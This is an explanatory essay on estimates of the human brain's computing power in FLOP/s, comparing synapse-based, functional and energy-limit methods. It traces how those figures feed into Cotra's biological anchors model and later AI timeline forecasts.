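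One of the interviewees, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), raised this problem in an online discussion of brain compute. He warned that Carlsmith had once interviewed him, so treating their two estimates as independent might count some of the same evidence twice. He added that, as he remembered it, Carlsmith had also interviewed many other neuroscientists.

### One FLOP or a thousand per synapse-second

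That discussion was with Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. For the sake of argument, both assumed 10^14 synapses, so they disagreed only about how many FLOP/s to count per synapse. Byrnes thought it was about 1 and davidad about 1,000, which gave 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Davidad's higher figure comes mostly from learning and memory. He models each small compartment of a neuron as about ten interacting variables that change in important, non-linear ways about 100 times a second. At one FLOP per variable per update, that makes 1,000 FLOP/s per compartment. How synapses strengthen and weaken also seems to depend on complicated timing, on a scale of about ten milliseconds. Davidad argues that a cell's internal chemistry can affect what the cell learns even if, as defenders of simple models often say, it is too slow to affect the signals passing through.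 He said his estimate would be much lower if it only had to cover running a brain that had finished learning.

Byrnes has argued, in reply to a similar point about protein signalling, that people easily confuse complexity with their own ignorance. A compiled program that learns chess looks inscrutable to someone who has never heard of the game, but someone who knows what the program is for could write it in a few days and wouldn't find it very complex. He thinks these slow processes matter more for how hard it is to create a human-level system than for how hard it is to run one.

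Marblestone's views fall between the two. He thought a synapse might behave like a machine with dozens of internal states, and that many factors might affect how it responds to a spike. But he would find thousands of FLOP per spike very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, davidad's figure comes to 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. Davidad doesn't count by spikes, however. His variables keep changing between spikes, so part of the dispute is whether a model has to update idle synapses.

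Both of their totals are inside the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, even though davidad assumes ten times more computation per synapse-second than the inputs behind that range allow. His total is at the top of the range rather than above it because he assumes the lower synapse count.

The functional method can't settle this dispute, because the machines it uses have stopped learning. An image classifier's connections are fixed after training, while neurons in the visual cortex keep changing. If davidad is right about how much computation learning takes, the functional estimates leave out most of what the brain needs, and all but the very top of the synapse-based range is too low. This kind of error could produce a high correlation, because it would affect both the FLOP allowance and the functional estimates.

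### What a working machine adds

A synapse-based estimate gives the computing power needed to run a brain model that nobody has built. It rests on the untested assumption that the model would do what a brain does. A functional estimate starts with a machine that people have tested on a task. EfficientNet-B2, for example, labels photographs with 10^10 FLOP/s, and that figure wouldn't change if dendrites turned out to be more complicated than neuroscientists think.

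The functional method can therefore provide evidence against some very high estimates of how much a neuron computes. David Beniaguev's network needed 2×10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one detailed model neuron. At that rate, the neurons in 1 per cent of V1 would need 6×10^16 to 6×10^17 FLOP/s, at least six million times what the classifier uses. Either that part of V1 does vastly more than recognise objects, or recognising objects doesn't require copying its neurons so precisely. The second seems much more likely, though doubts about what share of V1 to match with the classifier still apply.

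Chris Eliasmith's simulations come closest to combining the two methods. They use simple spiking neurons, updated every millisecond, to perform tasks such as recognising digits and continuing number sequences. A larger model of this kind that could do a wide range of human tasks would test the synapse-based range directly. For now, these simulations show that simple model neurons can perform some useful tasks, which a count of synapses can't establish.

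The two methods also have different largest uncertainties. For example, a mistake about what a synapse computes wouldn't affect an estimate of how much of V1 is used to recognise objects. Leaving learning aside, this is a good reason to think the correlation is well below 1, though the overlap in evidence and advisers makes it hard to say how far below.

Moravec's estimate, scaled by mass, is the most independent functional estimate. It shares almost nothing with the synapse-based method, but it isn't the most reliable because it leaves out much of what the retina does. The visual cortex estimates use more capable machines and come closest to the middle of the synapse-based range, but they depend most on guesses.

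### The energy limit

Physics provides a check that needs neither a synapse count nor a matched region. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information: Boltzmann's constant × temperature × the natural logarithm of 2. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, so:

**20 ÷ (3×10^-21) = 7×10^21 bits erased per second**

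If replacing the brain's work takes at most one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough. Stricter assumptions lower this limit. An 8-bit operation on an ordinary computer turns two numbers into one and so erases at least eight bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21. Current digital designs for 8-bit multiplication erase about 500 bits, which lowers it to 10^19.

The step from bits to FLOP is the weak one. The brain might not perform anything like a FLOP, and in theory a computer can do long calculations while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring a product of two primes. Each such number has only one pair of prime factors, so the answer preserves all the information in the question, but finding it can take an enormous number of operations.

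He finds arguments about the brain's hardware more convincing. A computer that erased almost nothing would need extremely precise components, and the brain is warm, noisy and wasteful by comparison. One spike in the cortex uses tens of billions of times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's main fuel, releases about 36 times that minimum. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 of these molecules a second, and Paul Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten to do the equivalent of one FLOP. That would limit the brain to 2×10^19 FLOP/s.

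Michael Frank, who works on computers that waste almost no energy, disagreed. He thought some processes in the brain might come close to that efficiency, though he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10 per cent chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

This check is largely independent of the other two methods. Both it and the firing-rate estimate use the brain's power consumption, but that figure is too well measured to cause a large error. However, the check's highest limit is 70,000 times the top of the synapse-based range, so it can't help decide between 10^15 and 10^19.

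### A communication estimate that counts spikes again

As a check, AI Impacts gives a much closer estimate of about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. It is based on how fast the brain moves information, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Engineers use TEPS to test how quickly a supercomputer can search a large network of connected points. In the brain, the points are neurons, the connections are synapses, and each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one traversal.

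AI Impacts puts the brain at 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. It then compares this with eight supercomputers, which had a median of about 530 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and multiplies:

**FLOP/s = spikes reaching synapses per second × 530**

The TEPS-based estimate uses the synapse-based formula with a different FLOP allowance. The group calculated its TEPS figures by multiplying its estimates of the synapse count, 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14, by its estimates of the firing rate, 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Carlsmith took his firing rate partly from the same work. If either input is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same factor, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

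The only new input is the ratio of 530, which reflects how engineers balanced calculation and communication in eight machines. That balance has changed over time, and the brain evolved under different constraints. AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated whether the brain has a similar ratio.

Christiano suggested another version, which compares the brain with a V100. If two machines move information at similar speeds and nothing else is known about them, it is reasonable to guess that they also calculate at similar speeds. Allowing about ten bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes a second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. The V100 is 10 to 300 times faster on these measures, which suggests that the brain needs no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

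This estimate depends on firing rates too, since 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second at ten bits a spike send about 10^11 bytes a second. It also depends on which feature of the brain and the V100 is compared. Matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. Matching its 20 watts of power would take a fifteenth of one V100, or about 7×10^12 FLOP/s.

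## How timeline models have weighted the two methods

The first people to forecast human-level AI from the brain's computing power relied on functional estimates. In the best-known models since 2020 that use a brain figure, the figure traces back to Carlsmith, who trusts the synapse-based method more. None of these forecasters gave the two methods numerical weights. They usually chose one method, sometimes checked it against another, and often added a margin in case the result was too low.

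### Forecasts from functional estimates

Hans Moravec relied on his retina-based estimate of 10^14 calculations per second rather than averaging it with his earlier results of 10^12 and 10^13. In his forecasts, he compared this figure with the speed of the computers people could buy. Carlsmith quotes Moravec's reply to the economist Robin Hanson that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", although a fast computer is useless without the right software. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

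Ray Kurzweil also started from functional estimates, but in his forecasts he used a higher figure, 10^16 calculations per second. He called this conservative because efforts to reverse-engineer the brain were still at an early stage. A higher figure is more conservative because it makes the forecast date later.

Kurzweil used the synapse-based method for a separate figure of 10^19, his estimate for copying a particular person's brain. He counted signals at synapses and allowed about 1,000 calculations for each. For a machine with human abilities, he used the functional method, which gave a figure a thousand times lower. The two figures don't conflict, because they are estimates for different tasks.

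Eric Drexler reached 10^15 FLOP/s from functional comparisons alone. This is 100 to 1,000 times his estimates from speech recognition and translation, and he thought it would exceed the brain's basic capacity, so it is closer to an upper bound than a best guess. Carlsmith also gives 10^15 FLOP/s, but says only that it is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks. Someone who accepts Drexler's comparisons should expect those tasks to need much less.

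### Carlsmith's weights

Carlsmith ranks his methods in words. He finds the synapse-based range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, partly because various experts are sympathetic to it and partly because of the direct arguments for it. He gives the functional estimates less weight for three reasons:

- Nobody knows how many FLOP/s a machine would need to do everything the matched region does.
- In the case of the visual cortex, it isn't clear what the matched region is doing.
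- In the case of the retina, the matched region may be unlike the rest of the brain.

These problems could easily make estimates based on image classifiers too low and those based on the retinal networks too high, so Carlsmith can't correct them all by the same factor. Instead, he gives the functional estimates less weight. He gives the least weight to those based on the retinal networks, even though they are the main functional evidence for a figure above his range.

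His preference for the synapse-based method barely changes the centre of his estimate. On a log scale, the midpoints of the four main groups of functional estimates (Moravec's retina figures, the retinal networks, the visual cortex, and Drexler's comparisons) average about 6×10^14 FLOP/s. The midpoint of the synapse-based range is 10^15, so any mixture of the two would also be close to 10^15. The choice among functional estimates matters much more. Using only the retinal networks, whose midpoint is 10^18, and weighting them equally with the synapse-based range would give 3×10^16.

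Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and puts the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He bases the second judgement mainly on the energy limit, though the other methods also point to lower figures.

These two probabilities are loose enough to allow, for example, a 40 per cent chance that the requirement is between 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives more specific probabilities, but only for the type of brain model behind his median of about 10^15. He chose this type because probabilities for the minimum possible FLOP/s would depend on questions he hadn't answered.

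Carlsmith described all these numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. Computers that existed in 2020, from a V100 GPU to the roughly $1 billion Fugaku supercomputer, already covered the figures he found most plausible. By Moravec's forecasting method, human-level AI would therefore have been close. Carlsmith warned against this conclusion because someone would still have to create the software.

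### The brain figure in Cotra's model

Carlsmith used FLOP/s as his unit mainly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed brain figures in that form. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), tried to forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Moravec had treated the brain figure as the speed of the computer that AI would need, whereas Cotra used it to estimate the computation needed to run a transformative system, and then estimated how much more it would take to train one. Training can mean running a system an enormous number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played about 5 million games of Go against itself.

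Cotra defined the brain's computing power with a thought experiment in which evolution runs again, but every neuron in every animal is replaced by some number of units that each perform one FLOP per second. She asked how many units per neuron it would take for roughly human-level intelligence to evolve over a similar period. To answer this, she estimated the computation needed to simulate synapses, drawing heavily on Carlsmith's work. Her range for the human brain was about 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^15 and a long tail of higher values.

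Cotra's median is the same as Carlsmith's, but she didn't reach it independently. She worked from an unpublished version of his report and also drew on discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both advised him. The functional estimates affected this stage of her model only to the extent that they had influenced Carlsmith.

### The adjustment from brains to AI systems

Cotra couldn't use the brain figure directly as the computing power needed to run an AI system, because that depends on how good the software is. Someone estimating the brain's computing power in 1980 might also have got 10^15 FLOP/s. Using that figure for AI in both 1980 and 2020 would imply that software hadn't improved in 40 years. She therefore needed to know how efficiently the AI systems of 2020 used computation compared with brains.

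One source of evidence was Christiano's comparison of human designs with their counterparts in nature, which found that the human designs tended to be 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient. This suggests that AI might need far more than 10^15 FLOP/s, but energy is an imperfect guide because a chip can use a lot of power per operation and still run a program that needs few operations.

Comparisons with animals suggested a smaller adjustment. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call it about as sophisticated as a bee. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used somewhat more computation and seemed more sophisticated than a bee. If AI systems match animals whose brains have similar computing power, the brain figure needs no adjustment.

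She also thought that engineers' ability to plan ahead and copy what evolution has already found roughly offset the very long time natural selection had to improve brains. A transformative system would need only the abilities useful today, such as those of a virtual assistant, whereas evolution also had to equip people to survive in their ancestral environment. She guessed that this reduced the computing power required by about a factor of ten.

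Cotra weighed these considerations by judgment, without a formula, and decided to raise the median tenfold, to 10^16 FLOP/s, and add two orders of magnitude to the standard deviation. Christiano's comparison, reduced tenfold for the narrower set of tasks, would have raised the median by a factor of 10 to 100. The animal comparisons, with the same reduction, would have lowered it tenfold. Her median is therefore at the bottom of the range from Christiano's comparison and well above the result from the animal comparisons.

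The final figure is in FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, quotes her example of a reader. People read about 3 to 4 words a second. A model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second uses about as much computation per subjective second as a person does.

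The added uncertainty is larger than most disagreements between the two methods. If the distribution were bell-shaped on a log scale with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the true figure would have about a one in three chance of being below 10^14 or above 10^18. Cotra's distribution is wider than that because it also includes her uncertainty about the brain. Replacing Carlsmith's median with Moravec's 10^14 would move the centre by at most half a standard deviation.

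In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes Cotra's 10^16 as the figure for a model ten times the size of a human brain. The extra factor of ten allows for digital brains being less efficient, though he notes that it could be too large or too small. Cotra's figure happens to equal Kurzweil's working figure, but his is for the brain and hers is for an AI system built with 2020 methods. It is a mistake to use 10^16 as her estimate of the brain, because it includes the adjustment.

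### Did functional evidence enter twice?

The bee comparison is close to a functional estimate because it matches a machine to a brain by what each can do, then compares their computing power. It uses the whole brain, so it doesn't require a guess about what share of the brain the machine replaces. However, the figure for the bee's brain comes from the same kind of analysis that Carlsmith used for humans. If AlphaStar is as capable as a bee and uses as much computation as the synapse-based method estimates for a bee's brain, then the two methods agree about bees.

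Functional evidence therefore entered Cotra's estimate twice, first through Carlsmith's use of the visual cortex and again when she compared AI systems with animals. This involves little double counting, because Carlsmith's evidence came from image classifiers and part of the visual cortex, while hers came from a game-playing system, a language model and insects. She also used the animal comparisons for a different purpose, to help decide how far to adjust the brain figure and not as a reason to revise it.

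The two uses share a weakness, because each depends on deciding when a machine matches a brain. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander objects to the claim that AlphaStar and a honeybee are equally impressive by asking, "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" Carlsmith makes much the same point with his question about horses and wheelbarrows.

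Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, tried to make the comparison more concrete by looking for the most impressive things honeybees can do. According to Karnofsky, Costa concluded that AI systems appeared able to do them. This is better evidence than a general impression, but several systems that each have one of a bee's skills are not equivalent to a single system that has them all and uses only as much computing power as a bee's brain.

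The comparison gets harder with larger animals. By Cotra's estimates, GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain. It could write fluent English, but it couldn't find its way through a field or escape from a cat, as a mouse can. Karnofsky compared it with a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word, which fits its abilities more naturally but not its size.

Cotra also checked her whole model by comparing AI systems with animals. She argued that if training a transformative system took ten orders of magnitude more computation than she estimated, the AI systems of 2020 should be nowhere near as capable as a fruit fly, whose brain is 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, they should be as capable as primates or large birds. The check assumes that the rest of her model is right about how training computation grows with size. It could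 reveal a very large error, but it couldn't help choose between brain estimates of 10^14 and 10^17.

### Synapses as a guide to parameters

Cotra also used synapse-based evidence to estimate how many parameters a transformative system would have, after estimating the computation needed to run it. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and she treated them as broadly analogous to synapses. She needed the parameter count because larger models usually need more training data.

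Existing networks typically performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. She estimated that a transformative system would process an input 0.1 to 10 times a second, partly because, according to Carlsmith's report, spikes reach each synapse about 0.1 to 2 times a second. She also used evidence from human behavior. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, and their reaction times range from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players.

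Multiplying the two ranges gives the computation per parameter:

**(1 to 100 FLOP) × (0.1 to 10 times a second) = 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s per parameter**

Carlsmith's equivalent range is 0.1 to 100 FLOP/s per synapse. At 10^16 FLOP/s, Cotra's range implies 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She expected developers to favour models with fewer parameters because they need less data, and settled on a central figure of 3×10^14, about the number of synapses in the brain.

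This makes her model less sensitive to errors in the firing rate than it may seem. If spikes reached synapses ten times less often than neuroscientists think, the brain figure would be ten times too high. Her estimate of how often a system uses its parameters would also be ten times too high if the firing rate were her only guide to it. The two errors would then cancel, and the number of parameters would stay the same. In practice they cancel only partly, because speech and reaction times also support her estimate of how often parameters are used.

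### The weights Cotra did assign

Cotra gave numerical weights to "anchors", her term for different ways of estimating the computation needed for training. The human brain figure appears in most of them. Epoch AI and Astral Codex Ten describe the anchors and their weights.

| Anchor | How it uses the brain figure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (three versions) | Running the system takes about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second | 65% |
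| Genome | Same as above, but the number of parameters comes from the size of the human genome | 10% |
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Evolution | Doesn't use the human figure; counts the computation of all ancestors with neurons | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes far more than any anchor suggests | 10% |

The three versions of the neural network anchor differ in how long a system must work before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. This "effective horizon" ranges from one subjective second to about 32 years and was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty.

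The anchors that use the human brain figure have 80 per cent of the weight. The lifetime anchor uses it most directly. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for the roughly 10^9 seconds from birth to age 32 performs 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor uses a figure for much simpler brains. In Alexander's account, it multiplies about 10^20 animals, mostly as simple as nematode worms, by 10^5 FLOP/s each and by 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

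Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because of evidence from existing systems. The anchor implied a good chance that a system trained with about as much computation as AlphaStar would already be transformative, and AlphaStar wasn't.

None of these weights reflects a judgment about the synapse-based and functional methods, and a reader could change all of them without affecting the figure of 10^15. When Cotra shared her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its estimates were "very much in flux" and said that she had concentrated on the structure of the model.

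### Figures that later models inherited

Later accounts often kept the brain figure but dropped the comparison of methods behind it. Astral Codex Ten explains Carlsmith's range by saying that most experts gave such numbers, and that about 10^15 synapses each receive about one spike a second, with each spike requiring about one FLOP, for a total of about 10^15 FLOP/s. The essay doesn't mention the visual cortex or the retina, so a reader wouldn't learn that Carlsmith had tried another method and found estimates from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

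Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people, builds on Cotra's. According to AI Futures Project, he used the same method to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI. He added a model of how AI could speed up AI research as it automated more of the work. He therefore took the brain figure from Cotra's method, and his addition doesn't address how synapses or retinas compare with machines.

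John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, using newer data from Epoch AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), his main corrections were to the estimates of how fast developers increase their computing power and improve their algorithms. He then reran the model with the new growth rates. So at least one forecast from 2025 still depended on a training requirement that traces back through Cotra's anchors to the brain.

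Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), simulates how AI automation could affect the economy. It converts the computation available for training and running AI into the share of work tasks that AI can do, an approach the paper describes as "inspired by" Moravec and Cotra. The AI Futures Project lists both GATE and Davidson's model as using Cotra's method to estimate the training requirement. But users who distrust brain-based figures can enter a different amount of computation for full automation and keep the rest of the model.

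*GATE* also gives more weight to the computation needed to run AI than Moravec's forecasts did. Once AI can do a task, the amount of work it does depends on how many copies the available computers can run. The brain figure affects counts of digital minds in the same way. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. At that rate, computers with a total of 10^21 FLOP/s could run a million systems that each use as much computation as a brain. At 10^17, the top of his range, they could run only 10,000. Most people who use his estimate take the single number without the range.

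### Time horizons in place of a brain figure

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, treats biological anchors as one stage in the history of forecasting from computation. Its own December 2025 model starts from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to automate coding, then model how that would speed up AI research.

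This approach needs no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. Each new AI system also adds a data point, but does little to help forecasters estimate how much arithmetic happens at a synapse. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the approach was better than biological anchors, but agreed that the trend could break or that time horizons might not translate neatly into automation of real work.

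Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with introducing the idea of time horizons. Her effective horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before it gets useful feedback during training, whereas METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished system can do. A system trained with a short effective horizon might still complete long tasks, for example by writing an essay one sentence at a time.

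Forecasters who use METR's measure still have to decide how long a horizon is long enough. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development. Like Cotra's tenfold adjustment, this is a judgement about how capable AI must be before it transforms the world, but it concerns the length of human projects and doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power.

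## How far a change in the brain figure moves a forecast

In Cotra's model, a tenfold rise in the brain figure moves the main estimates four to five years later at the growth rates she assumed, and about two years or less at more recent rates. A higher brain figure means a larger AI system, which takes more computation to run and more data to train.

### From brain FLOP/s to training compute

The lifetime anchor has the simpler formula:

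**Training FLOP = brain FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × about 1,000**

The 10^9 seconds are the about 32 years a person takes to grow up, and the factor of 1,000 allows for machines learning less efficiently than children. Cotra called this factor somewhat arbitrary, but she made it large because GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. The formula multiplies both numbers by the brain figure, so raising the brain figure tenfold raises training compute tenfold.

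The neural network anchors use a different formula:

**Training FLOP = model FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points**

The time per data point is the effective horizon. The number of data points depends on the size of the model, and Cotra assumed that it grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. She got the number of parameters by dividing the model's FLOP per subjective second by about 30, so it rises in step with the brain figure. If the brain figure is ten times higher, each second of training takes ten times as much computation, and the model needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as much data:

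**10 × 10^0.8 = 10^1.8 ≈ 63**

The exponent is uncertain. The studies Cotra reviewed gave values from 0.37 to 1.39, which would make the increase anything from 23-fold to 245-fold.

In her central case, a model with 3×10^14 parameters that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second needs about 10^13 data points. At 32 seconds per data point, the middle of her short-horizon range, training takes about 3×10^30 FLOP. Her own median is 10^31 because she multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single values.

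The table scales her medians for a brain figure of 10^15 to the two ends of the synapse-based range. It keeps her assumption that an AI system needs ten times the brain's computing power.

| Anchor | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2.5×10^27 | 10^31 | 4×10^34 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 8×10^30 | 3×10^34 | 10^38 |
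| Neural network, long horizon | 2.5×10^34 | 10^38 | 4×10^41 |
| Genome | 3×10^31 | 3×10^33 | 3×10^35 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 |

The genome anchor moves only tenfold for each tenfold change in the brain figure. It fixes the number of parameters at 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, so a larger brain figure doesn't increase the amount of data.

Changing the human brain figure doesn't by itself move the evolution anchor, which uses a figure for nematode worms instead. Cotra guessed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, and *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so her guess works out to roughly 1 FLOP/s per synapse. If the human figure is too low because synapses do more computation than people think, the worm figure is probably too low as well, and this anchor should also rise. It should stay where it is if the error is in the number of human synapses.

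Very low brain figures also have less effect than the table suggests. Cotra ruled out any training requirement below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar used, and gave less weight to anything from there up to 10^27, because no company had yet trained a transformative system with so little compute. These adjustments removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's. With a brain figure of 10^13, the lifetime median is 10^25, in the middle of the range she gave less weight.

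### Converting training compute into years

How long a delay lasts depends on how fast "effective compute" grows. This is the computation a developer can afford for a training run, multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. As Epoch AI summarises Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 years, and algorithms become twice as efficient every 2 to 3 years. Together these multiply effective compute by 2.4 to 2.6 a year, or 0.37 to 0.42 orders of magnitude. A 63-fold increase in the training requirement is 1.8 orders of magnitude:

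**1.8 ÷ 0.42 = 4.3 years, and 1.8 ÷ 0.37 = 4.8 years**

Growth has been much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Astral Codex Ten uses an Epoch estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If both rates continue, effective compute will grow 15-fold a year.

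Training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year, though. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales for a while if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer, but not indefinitely. The last row of the table assumes that training compute grows only as fast as chip sales.

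| Growth assumption | Effective compute per year | Delay if the brain figure rises tenfold | Delay from 10^13 to 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, after 2025 | 2.4–2.6× | 4.3–4.8 years | 17–19 years |
| Training compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 15× | 1.5 years | 6 years |
| Training compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | 7.5× | 2.1 years | 8 years |

The first row applies only while spending is growing quickly. Cotra capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, as she did, it would reach that cap in the early 2040s and then grow only as fast as the economy. After that, a tenfold rise in the brain figure would move the forecast date six to eight years later.

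These delays are for the neural network anchors, which have 65 per cent of the weight. Across all the anchors that give a number, a tenfold rise in the brain figure raises the training requirement by an average of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which delays the forecast by three and a half to four years at Cotra's growth rates.

### Whether it matters which method a forecaster trusts

Most choices of brain figure change the forecast little. The midpoints of the main functional estimates average about 6×10^14 FLOP/s. Using that figure instead of 10^15 would bring the forecast forward by about a year at Cotra's growth rates, and by a few months at recent rates. Using only the visual cortex estimates would delay it by about as much.

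A forecaster who relied only on the retinal networks, with their midpoint of 10^18, would get a delay of 13 to 15 years at Cotra's rates, or five or six years at recent rates. So the choice of estimate can matter a great deal, but mainly for someone who relies on the functional evidence that Carlsmith trusts least.

The effective horizon matters more than the brain figure. Switching from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one raises training compute from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, almost the same increase as raising the brain figure from 10^13 to 10^17 produces. Biologists can at least measure synapses and firing rates, but in 2020 nobody knew how much long experience a transformative system would need.

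Cotra illustrated the problem with a simple model in which a system learns some skills over seconds and others over years. A fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. Lowering this guess from 80 to 20 per cent multiplies training compute by about 150,000, as much as raising the brain figure nearly 800-fold. She thought that different intuitions about the horizon explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she had talked to.

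The relationship between model size and data has less effect. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, an exponent of 1 instead of 0.8. In a post about DeepMind's paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, nostalgebraist (2022) asked what this meant for Cotra's model. Jacob Hilton replied that if a transformative system were 100,000 times larger than existing ones, training it would take ten times more computation than Cotra had estimated, a delay of a few years. The brain figure would also matter slightly more, because a tenfold rise would increase training compute 100-fold instead of 63-fold. But Cotra had already given substantial weight to exponents of 1 and above, so nostalgebraist concluded that the finding mattered less than it first seemed.

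Algorithmic progress has a larger effect because it accumulates each year. Six halvings of the computation needed for training would cancel out a tenfold rise in the brain figure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate from more than 200 evaluations between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Six halvings would therefore take four years at the central estimate, and from one to 11 years across the interval. At the 2 to 3 years per halving that Cotra assumed, they would take 12 to 18 years.

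Spending has a smaller effect. If developers would never spend more than 0.1 per cent of GDP on a training run, instead of 1 per cent, the largest run they could afford would be a tenth the size. That is equivalent to raising the brain figure by a factor of 3.6.

Forecasters disagree about all these growth rates. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithms. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's own probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 2 per cent on conservative assumptions to 45 per cent on aggressive ones, with a best guess of 18 per cent.

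### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a better brain figure wouldn't help forecasts. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues through imaginary conversations with Moravec and Open Philanthropy that machines use resources differently from brains. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it when computers reach the brain's FLOP/s, or some multiple of that.

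He expected the first human-level AI to come from a method that Cotra's model doesn't describe. Its developers would find a method that needs less computation than training a model with 3×10^14 parameters on 10^13 data points using the algorithms of 2020, and it might not even have the quantities she was trying to estimate. On this view, changing the brain figure from 10^15 to 10^13 or 10^17 only changes the predicted date of a training run that won't happen.

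One odd feature of Cotra's model supports him. DeepMind's 2022 experiments produced Chinchilla, which outperformed an earlier system four times its size trained with the same amount of compute. Developers could therefore get better results for the same money. But in Cotra's model the brain figure sets the size of the system, so the experiments' finding that a system of a given size needs more data makes the forecast later. nostalgebraist observed that the model always requires a system that uses a certain amount of compute to run, however capable systems that use less become.

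Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the anchors in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford one brute-force way of building transformative AI. By then, they may well have used it or found something cheaper. The date is therefore a soft upper bound, so a new method that arrives sooner doesn't contradict it.

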